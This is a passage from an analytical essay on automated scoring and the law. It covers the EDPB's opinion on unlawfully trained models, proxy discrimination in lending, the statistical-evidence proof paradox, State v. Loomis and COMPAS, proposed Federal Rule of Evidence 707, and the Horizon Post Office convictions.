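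The European Data Protection Board considered the same problem in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024. Its answer depends largely on whether the finished model still contains personal data. The board treats a model as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining personal data from it about people in the training set, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant.

| State of the model | Who uses it | Effect of the unlawful training |
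|---|---|---|
| Still contains personal data | The developer | The regulator judges case by case whether the breach makes later use unlawful |
| Still contains personal data | Another organisation | That organisation should have checked whether the developer trained the model unlawfully |
| Anonymous | Anyone | The breach does not by itself make later use unlawful |

The board also says that regulators can order the erasure of a dataset or the model itself. The GDPR still applies to data about new people that a deployer enters into an anonymous model.

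This is more lenient than the American orders in one respect. A developer could train a model on records it took unlawfully, ensure that nobody can extract them, and perhaps keep selling the model after paying a fine. This leniency makes sense if the aim is to protect the people in the records, because an anonymous model no longer exposes them, but less sense if the aim is to deter unlawful collection. An opinion guides regulators but does not bind courts, so a judge might take a stricter view.

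None of this would help the benefits-office claimant much. Unlawful training doesn't show that her score is wrong, and a provider with permission for every record could still have built a model that overrates people with two jobs. She could best use the opinion to ask whether the office checked where the model came from before buying it.

### How a postcode replaces a barred input

A ban on an input achieves little if the system can infer the same information from other inputs. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 500 from each of two ethnic groups. In Group A, 70 per cent would repay a loan, and in Group B, 90 per cent would. Postcode X is home to 400 of the applicants from Group A and 100 from Group B, and the rest live in postcode Y.

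The law prohibits the lender from using ethnicity, so it removes the group from its data and leaves the postcode in. The repayment rates it then sees are

X: (400 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.9) / 500 = 74 per cent

Y: (100 × 0.7 + 400 × 0.9) / 500 = 86 per cent.

With a cutoff of 80 per cent, the lender refuses everyone in X, which is 80 per cent of Group A and 20 per cent of Group B.

Postcode predicts repayment only through its link with ethnicity. In both postcodes, 70 per cent of Group A members and 90 per cent of Group B members repay their loans. Suppose the lender earns €100 on each loan repaid and loses €400 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 80 per cent.

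| What the model uses | Group A refused | Group B refused | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 100% | 0% | €25,000 |
| Postcode only | 80% | 20% | €15,000 |
| Neither, and the lender approves everyone | 0% | 0% | €0 |

By using postcodes, the lender keeps 60 per cent of the profit it would make from open discrimination. The ban on using ethnicity still helps the 100 members of Group A who live in Y, because they can now borrow. But 100 members of Group B in X lose their loans, and 90 of them would have repaid.

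Prohibiting postcodes too would work in this example, although the lender would then have no way to tell its applicants apart and no profit to make from lending to them. Gillis's argument starts from the fact that real lenders have many more inputs.

### The input fallacy

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that controlling a lending algorithm's inputs can prevent it from discriminating. One of her examples is the credit card that Goldman Sachs issued for Apple. A customer complained that his credit limit was twenty times his wife's, and the bank replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis responds that a model can use a characteristic it was never given, because so much other information is correlated with it.

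To show this, she took records of mortgage applications in Boston, removed each applicant's age, and tried to predict from everything else whether they were older or younger than the local median. She did the same for marital status. Given one older and one younger applicant chosen at random, her model correctly identifies the older one about 84 per cent of the time. The equivalent figure for marital status is 90 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. The records held mostly traditional loan information, so a lender with access to people's shopping histories could probably do better.

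Her result for race makes a ban on postcodes look rather weak. The ordinary loan information in the Boston data predicted an applicant's race better than the postcode did. A regulator who wanted to remove every proxy would have to start deleting facts about income and debt, and would need a definition of a proxy to know when to stop. Nobody has agreed on one. Some inputs also reveal age or race only in combination, so a regulator who examined them one by one would miss the problem. (The plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* make a simpler claim of this kind about gaps in work history and disability.)

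Removing a protected characteristic can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis imagines a lender that cannot observe ability, which is equally common in both groups, and so uses college attendance as a proxy, although colleges have discriminated against the minority. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there are 900 majority and 100 minority borrowers. In each group, the able half repay 90 per cent of the time and the other half 50 per cent, so both groups have an overall repayment rate of 70 per cent. Nine in ten able people in the majority went to college, as did one in ten of the others. In the minority, two in five able people went, and none of the others.

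A model that uses only college attendance predicts, on average, that 71 per cent of the majority and 62 per cent of the minority will repay. It learns mainly from majority borrowers, among whom those who did not go to college are less likely to repay, and applies that pattern to minority borrowers, many of whom were able but never got a place. A model that also uses race predicts 70 per cent for both groups. According to Gillis, however, including race widens the gap when race is itself related to the outcome, as in the postcode example. She also questions whether American law would allow a lender to include race for this purpose.

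A lawmaker could publish a short list of permitted inputs instead of trying to identify every proxy. SCHUFA has done something similar voluntarily. In March 2026 it replaced a score that used about 250 pieces of data with one that uses 12. According to its own figures, 83 per cent of consumers stayed in the same risk class, 9 per cent moved up and 8 per cent moved down. Most of the 250 inputs therefore probably made little difference to most people. The figures do not show that the new score is equally accurate, since both scores could put someone in the same wrong class. SCHUFA says accuracy remains high and that its customers' tests confirm this.

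Gillis worries mainly that such lists favour people who already have a credit history. SCHUFA's twelve inputs include the ages of a person's oldest credit account and oldest credit card, and how long SCHUFA has known about the person. A nurse who moved to Germany last year and has always paid her rent on time will do badly on all three. According to a regulator's statement that Gillis quotes, an American lender's model that used wider data approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. These figures come from one lender, but they show a real drawback to set against the simplicity of a short list.

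### Testing outcomes instead

Gillis proposes that regulators examine what a lending system does by running its pricing rule on a set of hypothetical borrowers. They would check whether people in similar financial positions get similar prices, and whether the rule makes the gaps between groups larger or smaller than under a baseline, such as the lender's previous method. She deliberately sets no pass mark, because people disagree about what counts as discrimination.

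In the postcode example, a test would immediately reveal the refusal rates of 80 and 20 per cent, while a check of the inputs would find only that the lender had properly removed ethnicity. But the test would not show whether the postcode rule was an improvement, because that depends on the lender's earlier decisions. The rule would be progress if the lender had previously refused all of Group A and none of Group B, but much worse than before if it had approved everyone.

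Comparing similar people gives a clearer answer, but the regulator must first decide who is similar. Among people who would repay, the lender refuses 80 per cent of Group A (280 of 350) and 20 per cent of Group B (90 of 450). If a better input let the lender predict correctly who would default, it would refuse 30 per cent of Group A and 10 per cent of Group B, but nobody who would have repaid. The remaining gap may reflect an injustice, such as lower wages for the same work, but the lender's model did not create it. An outcome test that compared only overall refusal rates would find a gap in both cases.

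An American regulator would also face political resistance. Gillis's proposal builds on disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. In April 2025 a presidential order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing it, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing it from the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. (Anyone relying on the doctrine in a credit case should check the current text of that regulation.)

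### Reasons to keep exclusions

One reply to Gillis is that excluding a trait is a fair procedure, whatever it does to the gaps. A woman may reasonably object to a bank that charges her more *because* she is a woman, even if a bank that ignored her sex would have charged her the same. Gillis acknowledges this view but thinks it has little force when the model can recover what the lender removed. That seems right for marital status in her data, where the ban changes little. It is less convincing where the model recovers the trait poorly. In the postcode example, a member of Group A could get a loan by living in Y, whereas under open discrimination she would have been refused whatever else was true of her.

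Exclusions also protect interests that an outcome test does not measure. The Consumer Credit Directive bars lenders from using social network data, regardless of whether it would help or hurt any particular group. If lenders could use it, borrowers would have reason to watch what they posted and whom they befriended, and a test showing equal approval rates for men and women would not detect this loss. The rule on old cancer diagnoses has a similar purpose. Its supporters can accept that a former patient is a slightly higher risk and still think she should not pay more because of it fifteen years later.

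Rules about inputs are also easier to enforce before anyone gets hurt, because an inspector can read a list of inputs on the day a system starts. Outcome tests need realistic data, and a real lender would not know how many of the refused applicants in X would have repaid. They also require information about the characteristics that lenders must legally ignore. American lenders generally may not ask about race except for mortgages, so regulators looking for proxies have sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses, which are themselves proxies.

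A statistical test of the inputs could partly answer Gillis's objection that nobody can define a proxy. *Algorithmic Accountability*, which criticises policies that focus on outputs, proposes an "input accountability test" based on American employment discrimination law. Roughly, an input passes if its link with a protected group disappears after controlling for the legitimate quality it is supposed to measure. Postcode fails in the lending example because, even among people who would repay, 80 per cent of Group A live in X and only 20 per cent of Group B do. The test gives regulators something definite to check, but it needs a good measure of the legitimate quality. With millions of records, almost any input will also show some remaining link, so someone still has to decide how large a link is acceptable. The test also examines inputs one at a time, while Gillis's strongest examples involve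 combinations.

A lender can keep a characteristic out of its decisions and still use it to test them, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Article 10 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process especially sensitive data, under safeguards, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Under this approach, the benefits office would bar ethnicity from the fraud model, but an auditor would use it to compare how often the model flags honest claimants from different groups. If postcode explains the difference and does little to help detect fraud, the office should drop it from the model.

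Even with good exclusions and a good test, the model would still have inputs that predict fraud fairly. Honest people would still match people who cheat on those inputs, and the office would have only the group's record to judge whether a particular person was cheating.

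## Whether group statistics can justify a decision about one person

Suppose the benefits office corrects its records, stops using the postcode, and finds that 80 of every 100 people who score 91 have committed fraud. The claimant can reply that this is a fact about other people. Philosophers and lawyers have argued since the 1970s about how good that reply is, mostly using two hypothetical trials.

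### The gatecrasher and the prisoners

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published the first case in 1977, and *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* (Schauer, 2021) quotes it in full. A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a particular spectator paid or climbed over the fence. The probability that he didn't pay is 0.501. A civil claim normally succeeds if it is more likely true than not, so the organisers should be able to make him pay. Cohen thought this "manifestly unjust". The organisers could use the same evidence against every spectator and collect 1,000 admission fees on top of the 499 they already have.

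Group statistics can seem an inadequate basis for a verdict even when they put the probability far above 50.1 per cent. Charles Nesson, a law professor, devised a case in 1979 that illustrates this. In a common version, 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard. The other prisoner knew nothing of the plan and took no part, but nobody can tell which one he was. A prosecutor charges a prisoner chosen at random, who is 99 per cent likely to be guilty. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, cites a survey in which more than two-thirds of judges equated this with a probability of 95 per cent or less. Most people still think it would be wrong to convict the prisoner.

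The puzzle is that these three claims all look true but conflict:

1. A court should find against a defendant when the evidence makes the case against him probable enough.
2. In these cases, the statistics make it probable enough.
3. A court should not find against a defendant on such statistics alone.

Giving up the third claim would be the easy way out, and accuracy seems to favour it. Convicting all 100 prisoners would produce one wrong verdict, while acquitting them all would produce 99. What makes the resistance puzzling is that courts accept other evidence that is no more reliable. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two versions of a bus accident. In one, a witness who is right about 70 per cent of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other there is no witness, but the company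 owns 70 per cent of the buses in the area. Courts will generally act on the witness and not on the market share, though the risk of error is the same. (They are not entirely consistent. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp.* (1980), a Michigan court held Hertz liable for damage by a yellow truck with its logo, when Hertz owned 90 per cent of such trucks.)

### Evidence with a causal link to the fact

Thomson thinks the statistics lack a causal connection to what they are supposed to prove. In her example, a taxi weaving across the road makes Mrs Smith crash. She could not see its colour, but six in ten of the cabs in town that night belonged to Red Cab. If a witness said the cab looked red, its being red would explain why it looked that way to him. If Red Cab had given its drivers a drunken party that evening, the party would explain the driving. Red Cab's share of the town's cabs has no such connection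 with the crash. Her argument is roughly this:

1. A court that imposes liability needs some assurance that, if it is right, it is not right by luck.
2. Evidence provides this assurance only if it has a suitable causal connection to the disputed fact.
3. Group statistics alone usually lack that connection.
4. So a court should not impose liability on them alone.

Thomson does not object to statistical evidence as such. If the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs greatly from that of the local population, an intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection of a particular applicant. The pattern that the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* want to prove could therefore be evidence about each of them.

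But causally connected evidence can be less reliable than statistical evidence. Thomson accepts that a tired witness on a dark road may be right less often than a guess based on market share. A company wrongly made to pay Mrs Smith is no better off because the error came from a witness.

A fraud score would only partly pass this test. It combines in one number an undeclared wage payment, which may be part of the fraud itself, and having two employers, which is usually just a way of earning a living.

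### Evidence that would have been different

Enoch and colleagues look instead at what would have happened if the defendant were innocent. They call a belief sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it if it had been false. Someone with a one-in-a-million lottery ticket does not know that she has lost before she hears the result. She does know once she reads the winning numbers in a newspaper, because the newspaper would probably have printed her numbers if she had won. This is true even if the chance of a misprint leaves the probability that she won at one in a million.

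The argument about trials has the same form. A finding is better founded if it is sensitive, meaning that it would have been different had the facts been different. If another company's bus had caused the accident, the witness would probably not have named Blue Bus, but Blue Bus would still own 70 per cent of the buses. So only the finding based on the witness is sensitive.

Ross (2020), in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, points out that no false verdict can be sensitive on this definition. If several honest witnesses all make the same unlikely mistake, a court that believes them has reached a false verdict but has arguably done nothing wrong. It is therefore too strict to require every acceptable verdict to be sensitive.

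Enoch and colleagues raise a more damaging objection to their own idea. They ask which criminal justice system readers would choose for their children, one that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. Choosing the first seems perverse, so they conclude that the law should not give up accuracy for the sake of knowledge.

They instead defend the courts' caution by pointing to incentives. If a court will convict a prisoner on the 99 per cent figure whatever he does, the threat of punishment gives him no reason to stay out of the attack. This is a good reason for caution wherever the law is meant to influence conduct.

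The same argument counts heavily against a fraud score. If a person's score rises because she has two jobs and lives in a particular district, she cannot lower it by being honest. The argument applies less to a credit score, to the extent that the score depends on whether people have paid their bills.

### Errors that need an explanation

Martin Smith, a philosopher whose work Ross summarises, holds that evidence justifies a verdict only if a wrong verdict based on it would need a special explanation. If a witness names the wrong bus company, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a lie. But if the evidence is only that Blue Bus owns 70 per cent of the buses, no explanation is needed when the bus turns out to be one of the other 30 per cent. On this view, bare statistics do not justify a verdict, however high the probability.

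In Smith's example, a crowd takes 100 televisions from a shop during a riot, and the shop's records show that only one customer paid. The police stop Joel with one of the televisions. He could be the customer who paid, and if he is, no one has to explain why the evidence suggested he had stolen it.

This condition may exclude too much. Sometimes the only evidence against a suspect is a DNA match from a database, with perhaps a one-in-ten-million chance that the sample is not his. Chance matches happen and need no special explanation, so this evidence fails Smith's condition too. Marcello Di Bello worries that the condition would also exclude fingerprints, which are open to similar errors.

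Smith's account does usefully distinguish the score from the payroll record in the claimant's case. If she is honest and scores 91, the software company can say that some honest people always score that high. But if a payroll record shows wages she never received, somebody has to find out why. On this view, the office could properly base a decision on the record but not on the score, even though the record is one of the score's inputs. The record may still be wrong, as hers is, but she can dispute it.

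### Membership of a group

Renée Jorgensen, who has also published as Renée Bolinger, gives a moral answer. She understands the right to be treated as an individual as a right to a fair share of the burdens of law enforcement. Her argument can be put this way:

1. People should be able to foresee which facts will count against them and to avoid those facts by their own choices.
2. Nobody can avoid a trait they did not choose, such as their ethnicity.
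3. So an institution that treats such a trait as evidence of wrongdoing wrongs innocent people who have it, even if the statistics are accurate.

This explains very well what is wrong with suspecting someone because of her race, or because of a postcode that serves as a proxy for it. It is less helpful for the rodeo case, where the spectators chose to attend and do not belong to any disadvantaged group. Enoch and colleagues also deny that relying on statistical evidence punishes people for belonging to a group, since the court still punishes them for the crime. That reply works for the guilty but not for an innocent person, who has committed no crime and whom the court would have acquitted if she had not belonged to the group.

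Schauer gave a broader reply in a 2003 book defending statistical verdicts, where he argued that all evidence is ultimately general. A court believes a witness because people who see things in similar conditions usually report them correctly, which is a generalisation about other witnesses. Enoch and colleagues concede that of 100 buses their witness identifies as Blue Bus buses, about 30 will belong to someone else.

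If Schauer is right, "you are judging me by other people" is not a sufficient objection, since it would also apply to a payslip, which the office trusts because most payslips are accurate. But generalisations can still differ in what they show about a person. The one about payslips concerns how well they record what an employer paid this person, while the one about people with two jobs doesn't show whether she declared her wages.

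### A score that alleges no particular act

In his 2021 article, Schauer makes a different point, which matters more for AI decision systems. Courts start with a particular act and ask whether the defendant did it, not whether the defendant did *something* unlawful. There were 501 fraudulent entries to the rodeo, but the chance that a random spectator made any particular one is only 1 in 1,000.

This probably does not resolve Cohen's case, because the organisers could define the wrong as sitting in seat 412 without paying. That allegation looks specific enough, and the probability that it is true is 50.1 per cent. Schauer himself accepts that the bus case remains a puzzle, since everyone involved knows which accident is in dispute.

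A fraud score does not identify a month, a payment or a false statement, so the claimant has nothing definite to deny. Even the Robodebt letters demanded a particular sum. Before the office suspends a claimant's payments, it should at least have to say what it thinks she did.

Schauer is not sure that the law should always insist on this. A driver who covers 130 miles in 105 minutes must have broken a 65 mph limit somewhere, even if nobody can say where. He also imagines a man whom four women separately accuse of assault, with each accusation 80 per cent likely to be true. If the accusations are independent, the probability that at least one is true is

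1 − 0.2⁴ = 99.84 per cent.

A model that adds up warning signs is reliable only if the signs are independent. If four signs all come from one duplicated payroll record, together they are no stronger evidence than one.

### *State v. Loomis*

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin applied similar arguments to a real score. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the dismissed charges at sentencing.

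The judge received a background report with an assessment from COMPAS, a commercial program that the state's prison department used to plan treatment and supervision. COMPAS compares data on an offender with data on other people and rates the risk of misconduct before trial, reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The judge nevertheless mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

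Loomis argued that using the score violated due process for three reasons: he could not check its accuracy because the company kept its method secret, the score replaced an individual sentence with one based on group data, and it took his sex into account.

On accuracy, the court replied that Loomis could check the report's 21 questions and answers, including one that listed 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other information showed the scores were wrong. This only partly answers the objection, because a program can produce a bad score from correct facts. Cen and colleagues observe that a defendant who sees only his own answers and scores cannot tell whether the result reflects something about him, a group effect or a comparison with the wrong population. Loomis's expert testified that the sentencing court did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin.

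The court took the objection about group data more seriously. It accepted that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk individual. According to the prison department, a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and failures on supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. The court said that a sentence determined by the score would raise due process problems, but that a judge who considers the score with other information may reach a more individual sentence. Schauer's reply partly supports this, since a judge who treats failures on supervision as a sign of danger is also generalising from other offenders, although Loomis's failures were his own acts and the group data were not.

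The court held that including sex made the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it. (He had not brought a claim under the equal protection clause, which might have been stronger.) The two sides disagreed about how COMPAS used sex. Loomis said that it counted as a risk factor, which would raise men's scores. The state said that COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same sex. If men have higher raw scores on average, that method would give a man a lower rating than a woman with the same answers. The court ruled without knowing which account was right, so it did not know whether the use of sex had left Loomis worse off.

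No justice dissented, and Loomis lost. But the court limited what judges may do with the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and the scores may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether he can live safely in the community under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and warn that:

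- the company has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores;
- the scores rest on group data and identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS uses a national sample that nobody had yet validated for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment;
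- its developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The rule that a risk score may not be "determinative" can be read in two ways. Suppose a judge denies probation at ten points or more, and gives four for the offence, four for the defendant's record and three for the COMPAS score. The score is the smallest factor, but without it the total is eight and the defendant gets probation. If "determinative" means that the score changed the result, judges may use it only when it makes no difference. If it means that the score was the only reason, the score can decide every close case. Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to say that judges may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, but that distinction does not settle the example either.

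The sentencing judge later said that he had used the score to corroborate his other findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. But the score was weak corroboration, because COMPAS scores depend largely on criminal history, which he had already taken into account. Justice Abrahamson, in another concurrence, cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests performed as well as COMPAS. She also complained that her court did not understand the program and had refused to accept a brief from the company that made it.

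### Punishment, credit and inspections

A court that convicts someone asserts that they did something. A lender who refuses a loan is predicting whether the applicant would repay, which no witness could have seen because it hasn't happened yet. Statistics about similar borrowers directly address that question. An office that selects a file for inspection asserts only that the file is worth opening, and the inspection then produces evidence about that particular person, such as payslips and bank statements. The objections from causation and sensitivity are therefore strongest against convictions and weakest against inspections. Sentencing is harder to place, because the judge punishes a past act partly based on a forecast.

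Lenders also have options that courts lack. Ross notes that a court must find a defendant guilty or not, whereas a person can act on the belief that something is probably true. A lender who is unsure, for example, can offer a smaller loan.

The size of the possible harm matters too. Thomson argues that the more someone stands to lose from a mistaken assurance, compared with what they would lose by going without it, the surer one must be before giving it. The threshold for overrides by human reviewers, *C* / (*H* + *C*), expresses the same idea and can be applied to other decisions, with *C* as the harm of acting wrongly and *H* as the harm of wrongly failing to act. The figures here are illustrations:

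| Decision | *C* | *H* | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect a claimant's file | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| Refuse a loan, counting only the lender's losses | €100 | €400 | 20% |
| Refuse a loan, counting also €300 lost by a good applicant | €400 | €400 | 50% |
| Suspend housing support | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Convict | 10 | 1 | 91% |

The two rows on loans show that the decision depends heavily on whose losses count. A lender that considers only its own losses will refuse people who are 79 per cent likely to repay, so a legislature that cares about applicants has a reason to intervene.

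The rule cannot explain the last row. Nesson's prisoner is 99 per cent likely to be guilty, well above the 91 per cent threshold. The rule would acquit him only if we thought a wrongful conviction was more than 99 times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and few convictions based on eyewitnesses would meet that standard. So punishment seems to need a better kind of evidence as well as a high probability, and the incentive argument is the most convincing reason for requiring it.

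Being able to reverse a decision lowers the stakes only if someone discovers the mistake. A mistaken inspection tends to correct itself, because it can clear the person. The office can repay a suspended benefit, but repayment will not undo an eviction that followed, and nobody can give back years in prison. A lender could easily reverse a wrong refusal but, as with overrides, seldom learns that it was wrong.

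Even light burdens can add up, because a model tends to repeat the same mistake about the same people, while a witness who misidentifies a bus harms one company once. If a model overestimates the fraud risk of people with two jobs, it may select the claimant for inspection every month. At three hours per inspection, she would lose 36 hours a year. The office could limit how often it inspects anyone on the score alone, and choose some files at random. Random checks would spread the burden and would also find fraud among people with low scores, whom the office otherwise never examines.

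## When a system's output may be used as evidence

If the office suspends the claimant's payments and she appeals, it will probably rely on the score again, this time as evidence that she committed fraud. A judge might first have to decide whether the score is admissible. Evidence law has rules for what people say, documents and experts, but a number from a computer doesn't fit any of them well.

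### Hearsay, authentication and experts

Hearsay is a statement that someone made outside court and that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts often exclude it because the other side cannot cross-examine the person who made it. If a neighbour wrote to the office that the claimant had a secret job, her lawyer could object that the neighbour should come and answer questions. Nobody can put questions to a fraud model in this way. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, concludes that the hearsay rule probably does not apply to AI, because the cure for hearsay is cross-examination. (Jesse Furman is a federal judge who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the evidence rules of American federal courts.)

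Authentication is easier to satisfy but proves less. A party has to show that an item is what they claim it is, for instance that a printout came from the fraud model on 3 March. Under Rule 902(13) of the federal rules, a written certificate is enough. But a genuine printout can contain a wrong score. Rule 901(b)(9) mentions showing that a process "produces an accurate result", but the judge needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it does. According to *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, a memo to Furman's committee criticised this rule for confusing authentication with reliability, but warned that abolishing it could cause problems for simple machine evidence.

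Expert testimony is the closest match. Rule 702 lets a qualified expert give an opinion only if the party calling her shows that, more likely than not:

- her knowledge will help the judge or jury;
- she has based her opinion on sufficient facts or data;
- she used reliable principles and methods;
- she applied them reliably to the facts of the case.

A forensic accountant who testified that the claimant's income pattern indicated fraud would have to meet all of Rule 702's four requirements. If she had used the fraud model, the judge would examine it as part of her method. But Rule 702 governs expert witnesses, so it does not clearly apply when a party offers the same conclusion as a bare printout, or through an employee who can run the program but knows nothing else about it. A party with an unreliable program could therefore benefit from not calling an expert.

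### Proposed Rule 707 and its critics

The committee drafted a new Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025 covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert. If Rule 702 would apply to the same conclusion from a human witness, the output had to meet Rule 702's four requirements. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* repeats the committee's example of a patient who uses an AI diagnostic report to show that a doctor missed something. The draft exempted simple scientific instruments, such as thermometers and scales.

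By the February 2026 deadline, the committee had received 59 written comments. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. According to National Law Review, the American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, feared that judges would start demanding proof of reliability for location data and security footage that they now admit routinely. Others worried about the cost of experts, which a large company can afford more easily than an injured worker.

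Other critics thought the rule too weak. It would have let a party prove reliability without an expert, which the Washington Legal Foundation argued would encourage unreliable evidence. One witness at a public hearing in January (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) wanted standards written for machines instead of ones borrowed from "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses". But many experts use AI, so under separate standards a judge would have to test the same program under one rule when an expert presented it and under another when no expert did.

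The Department of Justice would prefer no rule. It told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI conclusions without experts, and that judges can already require an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties are now offering such conclusions without experts, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, said software that copies the contents of a phone may need no expert, but if a program then infers relationships from the messages, someone should have to show that its inferences are reliable.

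The shortage of examples seems a weak argument against the rule, because most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, and a defendant may plead guilty because of a program's conclusion before any judge has to rule on it. The shortage is a better reason to be careful about the rule's wording, since a committee with few cases to study has to guess what the wording will cover.

### A facial-recognition match under the redraft

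The committee rewrote the rule in May 2026. Furman mentions facial recognition as a case for the rule, where the witness merely "pressed the button". Suppose a camera films a robbery at night. A police officer uploads a still to a program that compares it with five million photographs, and the program returns the defendant's driving-licence picture. The prosecutor wants the officer to tell the jury that the system identified the defendant.

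| Clause of the redraft | What it requires | The officer's match |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Reliability | The requirements of Rule 702, now written out in full, if a human witness would have had to meet them | A person who compared faces professionally would testify as an expert, so the clause applies. The prosecutor must show that the program works on dark, grainy stills |
| (b) Foundation | Ordinarily an expert who explains how the system reliably produced the output; other proof in exceptional circumstances | The officer cannot explain it. Independent tests on similar images might be enough |
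| (c) Notice | Reasonable notice to the other side | The defence must learn of the match early enough to find its own expert |
| (d) Judicial notice | No proof for facts that a court can accept without evidence | This covers distances on Google Maps, but not the identity of a robber |
| (e) Definition | A machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set | A list of likely matches fits |

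Clause (b) was the main point of dispute. The committee also had a version that always required an expert to establish reliability, and another that required an expert to testify at trial as well. Its members preferred the middle course in the table. Andrea Roth, a law professor who advised the committee, assumed that a party could "provide" an expert without having the expert testify in every case, since experts already give judges their conclusions in writing. The jury might then hear only from the officer. In its draft note, the committee suggests that judges consider telling jurors not to assume output is reliable just because a machine produced it. That warning is a poor substitute for a witness who can tell jurors how often the program identifies the wrong person.

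According to the note, judges should also ask whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, whether anyone has tested the program in similar conditions, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have had access to it. If nobody can explain how a program reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result. The judge may still admit it if an expert describes how the developer trained the program and shows from tests that it seldom errs. This exception seems right, because a tested program that nobody can explain is a safer basis for a verdict than an untested program with a clear explanation.

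The redraft would still not prevent much of the harm that facial recognition does, because it applies only at trial. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a program matched his old licence photograph to a blurred picture of a man stealing watches. They held him for about 30 hours, and prosecutors later dropped the case. In 2024 the city settled with him for $300,000 and agreed that its police would not arrest anyone on a match alone. Rule 707 could not have helped him, because his case never reached a jury. The federal evidence rules also mostly do not govern arrest warrants or sentencing, so Rule 707 would not cover a score like the one in *Loomis*.

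The changes were large enough to require a second round of public comment, and the committee decided not to start one. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that the rule was then more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. In place of a comment round, the committee invited technical experts and practising lawyers to a session in Boston on 15 October 2026, which also discussed proposed Rule 901(c) on faked media. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the panellists struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By 3 November, officials were moving closer to shelving the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026). For now, a judge who doubts the officer's match has to rely on the existing rules.

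The definition is hard to get right. A thermostat arguably meets clause (e), because it makes decisions that affect a real environment, for an objective that a person has set. The draft note, however, asks judges to consider a longer description by Congress, which would probably exclude thermostats. Software that only adds up transactions makes no prediction, recommendation or decision, so it would probably fall outside the redraft, even though software of that kind produced the worst known failure of computer evidence.

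### The Horizon convictions

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches then showed shortfalls that the subpostmasters who ran them could not explain. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences in cases that involved Horizon's figures. The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself.

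In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, of stealing £74,000. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to fifteen months in prison. Her lawyers had asked for more information about faults in Horizon and argued that she could not have a fair trial without it, but the trial went ahead. Other subpostmasters never tested Horizon's figures in court. Jo Hamilton, for example, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a charge of theft.

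In *Bates v Post Office* (2019), a civil case brought by 555 claimants, the judge found that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and had done so many times, and that Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate and disclose problems with Horizon, and had in effect reversed the burden of proof by treating a shortfall on the screen as a loss that the accused had to explain. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in May 2024, and Scotland passed its own law.

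### The presumption that computers work

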